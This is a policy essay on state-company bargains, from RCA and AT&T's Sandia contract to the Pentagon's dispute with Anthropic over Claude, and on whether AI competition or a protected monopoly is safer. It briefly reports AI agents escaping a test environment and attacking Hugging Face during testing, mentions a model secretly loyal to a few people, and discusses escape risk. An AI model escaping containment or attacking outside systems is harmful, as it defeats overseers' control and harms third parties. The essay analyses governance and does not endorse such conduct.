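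The Navy then tried to support a competitor by returning patents to Federal Telegraph, a Californian company with a contract to build radio stations in China. But Federal was short of money, and in September 1922 it put the project into a joint company in which RCA held 70%.

The Navy had helped create RCA but had no power to discipline it. The government had to use antitrust law, which was slow. The Federal Trade Commission investigated for four years, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*, and the Justice Department sued in 1930. The consent decree that a federal court in Delaware entered in 1932, in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*, came almost twelve years after Hooper's first complaint. It required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their RCA shares within three years and remove their people from its board. It also barred the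 companies from enforcing the exclusive terms of their patent agreements. In 1958, RCA's patents led to another decree, under which it agreed to put about 100 colour television patents into a free pool, Time reported.

### AT&T at Sandia

AT&T's bargain with the state began when President Harry Truman asked it to run Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that turned nuclear devices designed at Los Alamos into weapons the armed forces could use. The University of California managed Sandia but did not want to make weapons in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the bomb, preferred AT&T because it had both a great laboratory and factories. On 13 May 1949 Truman wrote to the company that it had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest".

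Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to separate that laboratory from those factories. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), an official Sandia history, describes how AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, dealt with the contradiction. He wanted an assurance that the government would not use the contract against AT&T in court. In June the head of the antitrust division agreed that the commission could go ahead. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then spoke to Truman. Afterwards Wilson recorded that Lilienthal had hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit. In his acceptance letter of 1 July, Wilson pointed out that the suit would destroy the combination that qualified AT&T for the job.

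Sandia Corporation, a new subsidiary of AT&T's manufacturer Western Electric, took over on 1 November. The main terms were unusual:

- The government reimbursed every cost, except where senior officers had acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct.
- AT&T took no profit and no fee. Until 1983 it could sell Sandia nothing but communications equipment.
- The government owned the buildings and accepted liability for accidents, even negligent ones.
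- The commission decided whether to patent Sandia's inventions and who would own them. AT&T could use the government's patents from Sandia under a non-exclusive licence.

Sandia Corporation's own assets were $1,000 in savings bonds. In 1979 its staff showed a disbelieving US marshal the box that held them.

Leroy Wilson had insisted on taking no fee, because a profit on atomic bombs could have brought AT&T the kind of publicity that DuPont suffered after the First World War. General James McCormack of the commission wanted to pay one, so that the commission could criticise the work and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Unlike a utility with a rate base, a contractor that earns nothing has no reason to inflate its costs. But McCormack had a point, because a government that pays no fee loses its mildest punishment, which is withholding payment. The contract first required "good industrial practice"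 and later Western Electric's own practices, so the company in effect set the standard by which it was judged.

Furman, Sandia's own historian, predictably judges the arrangement a success. Better evidence is that the government kept renewing the contract until 1993, when Martin Marietta took over. Critics at the time thought it typified the military-industrial complex, and some suspected that AT&T had accepted mainly to improve its position in the antitrust suit. Furman doubts this, and Sandia Lab News (1974) suggests that the company was not very keen on the work. But AT&T could benefit without having planned to. Once Bell was building nuclear weapons, the armed forces had their own reason to keep it whole, and the Defense Department argued for doing so before the 1956 settlement.

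### The Pentagon's objections in 1981

The Defense Department made the same argument in the second antitrust case, this time about the telephone network. In the spring of 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the suit and told a Senate committee that the Bell network had to stay together because the country's strategic forces relied on it. After a nuclear attack, a single manager could reroute calls around destroyed exchanges. If several companies owned the network, the military would have to deal with each of them, and none would be responsible for the whole line. The Commerce Department also wanted the case dropped.

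The objection failed partly because the decision fell to William Baxter of the antitrust division, who was determined to win. Attorney General William French Smith took no part in the case because he had been a director of a Bell company in California. President Reagan could have ordered Baxter to stop but did not. Dropping the case would also have looked like a favour because, unlike in the 1950s, the government had already presented its evidence in open court and Judge Greene had refused to dismiss the case.

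The Pentagon also demanded more than it needed, because someone could coordinate the network in an emergency without one company owning it. The 1982 decree made the regional companies maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and government and industry opened a joint centre in 1984. No nuclear attack has tested the new arrangement, so nobody can say that Weinberger was wrong about the worst case. Still, when a ministry says it needs a company intact, it is worth asking which function it fears losing.

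### Stigler's theory of capture

Stigler's 1971 theory of capture is one explanation of why governments protect companies. Stigler argued that industries try to acquire the state's power to compel, which they can use to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In return, they give politicians votes and money. The industry usually wins because each company has much more at stake than each customer. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads, while limits were stricter where lorries competed more directly with the railways.

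RCA's founding does not fit this theory well. The Navy approached General Electric, which would have preferred to sell its alternators, and Daniels refused the monopoly the company wanted. RCA's later conduct fits better, since it used its position to keep out competitors and control the tubes they needed. But RCA did not capture the Navy, which turned against the company within about a year and found it could do little.

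Sandia fits Stigler's theory less well, because AT&T provided the government with work instead of votes or money. The Defense Department defended Bell because it sincerely believed it needed the company, not because it had been bribed or misled. Its officials heard about the benefits of an integrated Bell every day, while telephone customers and would-be competitors had no similar way to reach them. The result in 1956 was much what Stigler would have predicted, but the result in 1981 was not, because the Justice Department and the court did not need Bell's services. Stigler's theory explains why a company wants protection, but dependence better explains why the military gave it.

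### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has dealt with Anthropic in almost the opposite way. Anthropic let the department use Claude, but its contracts banned using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

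The government's case deserves more respect than it sometimes gets. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a secret operation abroad. A commander needs to know before a battle that the software will work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it disliked an operation. There is also a democratic argument that officials chosen by voters, rather than Anthropic's managers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

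Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch to turn Claude off. It argued that it had stated its limits openly and that a customer who dislikes a contract can buy from someone else. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also argued that the department contradicted itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former military leaders.

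### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Only the D.C. Circuit may review the other designation, which relied on a 2018 procurement law. That court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

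The 2018 law targets anyone who might sabotage a product, maliciously add harmful functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in a way that denies or disrupts its use. The majority read "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts and so excluded a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself.

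The rulings disagree more about the facts than about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin saw the designation as retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw it as a response to a refusal to accept an essential contract term. The timing somewhat supports the D.C. Circuit, since the designation came within days of the refusal. Both motives may well have played a part.

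Henderson's reading of the law seems better. Almost every software company updates its products and limits how customers may use them, so the majority's definition could cover nearly any supplier that refuses a government request. The law does require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the government had an obvious one, which was to stop buying Claude. That alone would not have removed Claude from its contractors' systems, but the government could have required its removal in contracts for sensitive work. The majority accepted a "clean break" because examining each use would have been slow and costly.

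On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending on 20 November.

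Anthropic survived the designation easily enough to hold the largest share offering on record that month. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in.

### The Defense Production Act as a threat

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act before he turned to the designation, the legal website Lawfare reported. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Congress has to renew most of it every few years. Companies that comply are paid and are not liable to the customers whose orders they delay.

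The act would work well for an order of computing time or for access to a model that a developer already sells. It would be harder to use for what Hegseth wanted, which was Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms. The government could have answered that the phrase covers price and payment, not how the military uses a product. If the order had required Anthropic to retrain Claude without its restrictions, the company would have had a stronger defence, that it did not supply such a model.

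The act is for products the country cannot do without, whereas the designation is for products too risky to keep. Hegseth moved from one position to the other within a week, which makes both look like tactics in the same dispute, although the military can need a product and still distrust its maker.

### Restrictions on new models

In mid-2026 officials influenced the public release of models as well as the military's purchases. Axios reported that fears about hacking led the federal government to intervene over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios described this as improvised regulation by an administration that publicly favoured deregulation.

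Officials had a reasonable case for acting. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as soon as it is released, while defenders need time to repair their systems. The government may know about weak points in its own networks that it cannot discuss with a developer, and Congress might take years to pass a law. But a delay of a few weeks can erase much of a developer's lead over its nearest competitor, and a developer cannot prepare for improvised rules or show that it has met them.

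Stigler would expect the leading developers to turn such controls to their advantage. There is some sign of this, since the heads of all three companies published plans for permanent oversight during the same weeks, and small companies would find certification harder than large ones. But the interventions applied to the leading developers, which would not be expected of a captured government.

| Arrangement | What the state wants | What the company receives | How the state can punish it |
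|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1919 | American control of long-distance radio | Help with patents and foreign deals | Antitrust suit |
| Sandia, 1949 | Industrial management of weapons work | Its costs, cover for accidents and an ally in Washington | Ending the contract |
| "Any lawful use" contract | A model without the company's limits | Payment and other defence business | Exclusion as a supply-chain risk |
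| Defense Production Act order | First place in the queue | Payment and protection from other customers' claims | Fines or prosecution |
| Restriction on a release | Time to prepare | Nothing definite | Further delay |

RCA and AT&T were protected for years, while the AI companies have mostly received payment or permission to carry on. The difference is that the Pentagon can choose between several strong developers, so it can punish one and still use the others. If only one developer could do the work, the government might have to accept its conditions, however unreasonable, and overlook its accidents.

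### A regulator that is also a customer

Leading developers earn most of their income from businesses and consumers, and the Pentagon is not yet the main customer of any of them. Even now, though, officials may go easy on a supplier they need, as they did with Bell, or use a security power to punish a company whose safety limits get in their way. In either case, the public cannot rely on the officials who buy a model to judge it as well.

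The most useful protection is to have different agencies regulate the company and buy from it. Baxter's division bought nothing from AT&T, so he could resist Weinberger. An AI regulator should have its own budget and staff, and the military should give it any objections in writing. If the objections are secret, a judge with access to the evidence could review them. The regulator would also need to watch the government's use of a restricted model. An agency that delays a release because the model finds software flaws might be tempted to exploit those flaws while everyone else waits.

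Officials should also have to publish any promise of protection. The Defense Production Act already has a procedure for this. It gives competitors that cooperate for national defence a legal defence against antitrust claims, but only after the attorney general finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Lilienthal's hint to Leroy Wilson would not have met that standard.

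The government could avoid some of these conflicts by writing better contracts. The D.C. Circuit worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour with each new version. A contract could let the military test every version, reject any it didn't want, and keep running, on computers Anthropic could not reach, the last one it had accepted. Commanders would then know in advance what the model would refuse to do, and could buy another model for those tasks. The military would have to keep at least two suppliers ready, which costs more than relying on one. It would also have to let a supplier refuse some work without calling the supplier a threat.

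## Whether protection from competition makes a company safer

The Pentagon gains from having several AI developers to choose from, but many people who worry about AI think competition among those developers is the main danger. Because a company with no competitors could take its time, they have a reason to favour a protected monopoly, separate from any argument about prices or duplicated research.

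### The argument for fewer developers

The argument has four premises:

1. Competition makes developers hurry, and hurrying makes them careless.
2. Fewer developers would hurry less.
3. Secure profits would pay for caution.
4. Inspectors can watch one company more closely than several.

Even the developers accept that they hurry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower improvement of AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer can therefore stop while its competitors continue, but stopping puts it at a disadvantage.

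Competition can also make developers more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products. The incentive to sell safer products depends on what customers can see. A bank will notice if a coding agent deletes its files, but it won't know if an unreleased model nearly escaped from a test.

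Fewer developers would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of five developers, three American and two foreign, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If the three American companies merged, and the new company was as careful as each had been, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. But the merged company would have the computing power of all three and might run as many risky experiments as they had, in which case the risk would hardly change.

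Foreign and open-weight competitors would also limit how long the merged company could pause. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so if the company paused for six months, anyone might be able to download a better model. Competitors that depended on copying the leader would slow down too, but nobody knows how many depend on it.

Secure profits would let a protected company hire more safety staff, but without competitors it would have less reason to listen to them. At present, a researcher whose managers ignore a warning can join a competitor, and a worried customer can buy elsewhere. AT&T had secure profits for decades and ran a reliable network, but customers who disliked its compulsory adaptors could not switch to another phone company.

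Some evidence supports the premise about inspection, because experienced inspectors are scarce. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the American nuclear plants furthest from the regulator's regional offices tend to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling inspectors' experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but the researchers estimate that this would prevent about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry. With only one AI developer, the best inspectors could all be assigned to it.

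Competition also makes developers secretive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A monopolist would have less reason to withhold evidence, though it would still worry about foreign competitors. But its inspectors would have nothing to compare it with, whereas an inspector who visits three developers can ask one why it missed a flaw that the other two found.

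A monopoly is also a single point of failure. In January 1990 a programming error spread through AT&T's long-distance network, whose 114 main switches ran the same software. For nine hours, about half the calls on the network failed. Thanks to the break-up, some callers could switch to MCI or Sprint. If every American bank and hospital relied on the same AI model, a hidden flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

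### One Western project

Forethought's 2024 analysis is about a single Western project to build AGI, but much of its reasoning applies to a protected private company. A single project might gain a larger lead over China by pooling the West's computing power, which would give it more time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China could pool its own computing power in response, and a government that had created a monopoly to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause.

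The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit. The government could instead require strong security at every company.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. When several developers are at the frontier, each has competitors with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. A lone developer could more easily make its model secretly loyal to a few managers or politicians. It could also keep its best models for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. The law could require the company to share access and submit to outside checks, but Forethought asks what would make the company obey once it had enormous power.

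The paper's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. The judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from this below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was far higher might accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for a slower race.

"Intelsat for AGI", William MacAskill's 2026 proposal published by Forethought, takes a more favourable view of a monopoly. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But he wants several governments to share control so that no country could seize the project, and he would begin with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. His monopoly would therefore speed up AI development at first and slow it only later. A protected American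 company would lack the foreign partners that are supposed to make the arrangement safe, so neither analysis gives much support to protecting one.

### Nuclear plants sold to competitive companies

Two American industries have moved from regulated prices to competition while their safety regulators stayed in place. Around 2000, about half the country's nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity on competitive wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

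*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the reactors that stayed under price regulation. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every plant, such as better equipment. Hausman also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

Safety seemed to improve after the sales, half of which had taken place by about 2001. The plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman cites another study which found that the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the improvement did not come from running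 them less.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the reported improvement in safety. They looked at unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the earlier data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is therefore doubtful that competition made the plants safer, but neither study reports the decline in safety that critics had predicted.

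Hausman's explanation is that a competitive owner loses its profits whenever a reactor stops, while a utility may be able to recover its costs from customers. This incentive only works if a strict regulator can close an unsafe plant. Hausman adds that owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs.

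AI has no standing regulator of that kind, although the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic temporarily disable its Fable 5 model. A developer that expected to lose months of sales after an escape would have a reason to prevent one, whether or not it had competitors.

### Airlines after 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and inspect airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, who had run the agency that controlled fares and campaigned to end its powers, later reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45% below their average in the six or twelve years before the act, depending on the measure.

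That is weaker evidence than the nuclear study, because every airline was deregulated at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Flying had been getting safer for decades as aircraft and navigation improved, and safety might have improved just as much under the old rules. But a large increase in carelessness should have shown up in the figures.

In a study published in 1990, Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, compared the profits and accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This gives some support to the idea that profits fund safety precautions.

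It fits well with Hausman's warning about plants near closure. Both suggest that a company in financial trouble is more dangerous than one with competitors. For AI, this would mean watching the developer with the largest losses especially closely, which currently seems to be OpenAI. Guaranteeing one developer's profits would cost much more and would not change how foreign developers behave.

### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

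After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives hear them in front of their peers. An insurer that the companies own also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

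Each nuclear company had good reason to care about the others' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the government issued no new operating licences for almost a year, even to companies that had done nothing wrong. The companies also shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident did more damage than a plant's own insurance covered, the owner of every reactor in the country had to contribute. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total cover at about $660 million.

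The law also gave each operator less reason to be careful, according to the economist Anthony Heyes, because it largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants. The shared payment was only $5 million per reactor in 1979, so fear of an industry-wide shutdown probably did more than the shared liability to create INPO. A similar law for AI would need much larger payments to make OpenAI care about an accident at Google.

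INPO also depended on the government's power to close plants. It had warned Philadelphia Electric for years about the Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

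INPO's history offers some support for protected monopolies. Most of its founding members were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers do compete, and an engineer on loan from Google could learn a lot from a week inspecting Anthropic. An AI version of INPO could avoid this by employing its own inspectors and having them examine only test environments, computer security and accident reports. INPO continued to work after half the reactors moved into competitive markets, so competition does not make mutual inspection impossible.

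### NERC and FINRA

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. It leaves several companies in place, and unlike INPO, it publishes binding rules.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) got its present powers after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry already had reliability rules, but companies could ignore them. In 2005 Congress made such rules mandatory under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Industry engineers draft the rules and companies vote on them, but NERC's independent board and then FERC must approve them. NERC can fine a company about $1 million a day for each violation, adjusted for inflation. In 2019 it fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of its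 security rules.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must join it to deal with the public. It inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty ever, fining the online broker Robinhood $57 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about ten hours, so an AI regulator would need larger fines or the power to stop a model.

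Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that FERC can order NERC to propose a rule on a given subject but has no good remedy if the proposal is inadequate, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so that it could set a deadline for the industry body to propose a rule and write the rule itself if the body failed to. Companies would then have a reason to produce a serious rule of their own.

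| | NERC | FINRA | Google's proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Electricity suppliers, and so their customers | Brokerage firms | Frontier developers |
| Who sits on the board | Independent trustees | 12 public and 10 industry members | Independent and industry members, in unspecified numbers |
| Who supervises | FERC | SEC | A federal department, still to be chosen |
| Main penalties | Fines | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not specified |

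Self-regulation has had serious failures too. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme ever discovered, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners visited his firm and did not find the fraud. FINRA said in its defence that the fraud took place in an investment-advice business it had no authority to inspect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

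### Google's proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", modelled on NERC, FINRA and similar bodies. It could pay market salaries, which government agencies cannot, and its staff could hold security clearances. Developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would become members. Google wants to replace this threshold quickly with tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

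At first, each developer would write its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also declare before a major release that it had followed the framework. Common technical standards and audits of the models themselves would come later.

The early audits look weak. Auditors would read a fixed set of documents, such as the summaries that developers publish with their models. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which only the regulator would see. PwC's reviews of Facebook had a similar weakness. A developer with a vague framework would also find the audit easy to pass.

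The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a release. Google wants standards for building and testing models, but the declaration comes only before release. Thomas would require even models used only by the developer's own staff to pass safety tests. That requirement would have covered the models involved in the July attack.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. A draft executive order followed, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* suggests the regulator will not be created soon.

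### Rules that protect the leaders

Critics object that such a body would entrench the companies that run it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion from FINRA can mean expulsion from the industry. If every frontier model needed a certificate, an AI regulator could likewise keep a developer off the market. The leading developers would then have a say in whether their competitors could sell anything, and capture theory predicts that they would use it. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that Google is helping to decide which dangers the rules cover.

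Thomas replies that the cost of taking part would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. This is right about fees, but a delay can do more damage. A start-up might run out of money while waiting three months for a certificate, while Google could rely on income from its other businesses. The regulator should therefore have to decide within a fixed time and explain any refusal to an official who can overrule it.

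Several of Thomas's other suggestions would help. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and developers would elect the industry members jointly instead of each having a seat. A new independent member would need the support of both groups. The supervising agency would decide which companies had to join, because existing members would be tempted to choose criteria that suited themselves. Companies that rent out computing power would fund the regulator, so that it did not depend on a few large developers.

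Open-weight models need separate treatment, since their developers may have no reason to apply for a certificate. Thomas would have the government test them at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. American companies could then use a registered model without paying for their own tests. This would be much fairer to small companies than making each of them certify the same free model, but it would not stop a determined individual from downloading a model that had failed.

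A regulator could also be too hard on the leading developers. Members who vote on each other's rules want strict rules for their competitors, and Thomas expects this to encourage enforcement. Three developers of similar size might check one another reasonably well. If one pulled far ahead, the others could use the rules to hold it back, so the independent members would still have to judge whether a complaint was really about safety.

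### Agreed limits on capability

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Companies could still compete on price and service, so the plan aims to slow development the way people hope a monopoly would, without creating one.

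The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the idea came from Jakub Pachocki. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p each time, its average loss L over N tokens and its perplexity are

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

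A lower perplexity means a better model. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures, but thought pretraining loss was an inadequate basis for a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and would have a strong incentive to do so.

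Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. For instance, a developer could leave out training text that improves prediction but adds little to the abilities it cares about. An agreement would need several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do, and outsiders would have to run some of them.

Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without compliance checks, each developer would have to trust its competitors not to train a better model in secret. A company that kept its promise could then lose customers to one that did not. FINRA and NERC avoid this problem because their rules are compulsory and their inspectors can demand records.

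### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is also the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

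Companies that cooperate on safety can also delay improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction, in effect by agreeing that none would fit a better device before the others. The case ended in a consent decree that year. AI developers could similarly delay an expensive safeguard by agreeing that none would adopt it until all were ready.

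Frontier AI companies would gain financially from a slowdown. Each could spend less on training without falling behind, and the current ranking would last longer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That is too harsh as a general verdict, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. But the companies' financial interest is a good reason not to let them write the exemption.

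They could avoid the problem in two ways. A federal agency could set the limit, since companies that obey the same regulation have not made an agreement with each other, but this would require new legislation. Or each developer could announce its own limit, as Pachocki suggested. A developer may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but if executives had settled on the limit together beforehand, a court could treat the separate announcements as an agreement.

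Thomas proposes a third route that would not require Congress to act. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to form a provisional self-regulator, with protection from antitrust suits. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let suppliers of masks and other medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. The act requires the attorney general's written finding and requires officials to oversee the meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

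The act would suit an agreement to test models for hacking skills or to report when they escape, because both clearly concern national defence. It would be less suitable for an agreement to stop improving models, since Congress intended the act mainly to increase industrial output. A competitor or customer that sued over a slowdown might persuade a court that the agreement went beyond what the act allows.

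Congress could write a new antitrust exemption that lets developers discuss tests, accidents and the conditions for training stronger models, but not prices, wages or customers. Officials should set any limit on training themselves, after hearing from the companies, smaller competitors and outside scientists. The exemption should expire within about two years, so that the leading companies have to justify slower development again once their models, and perhaps their ranking, have changed.
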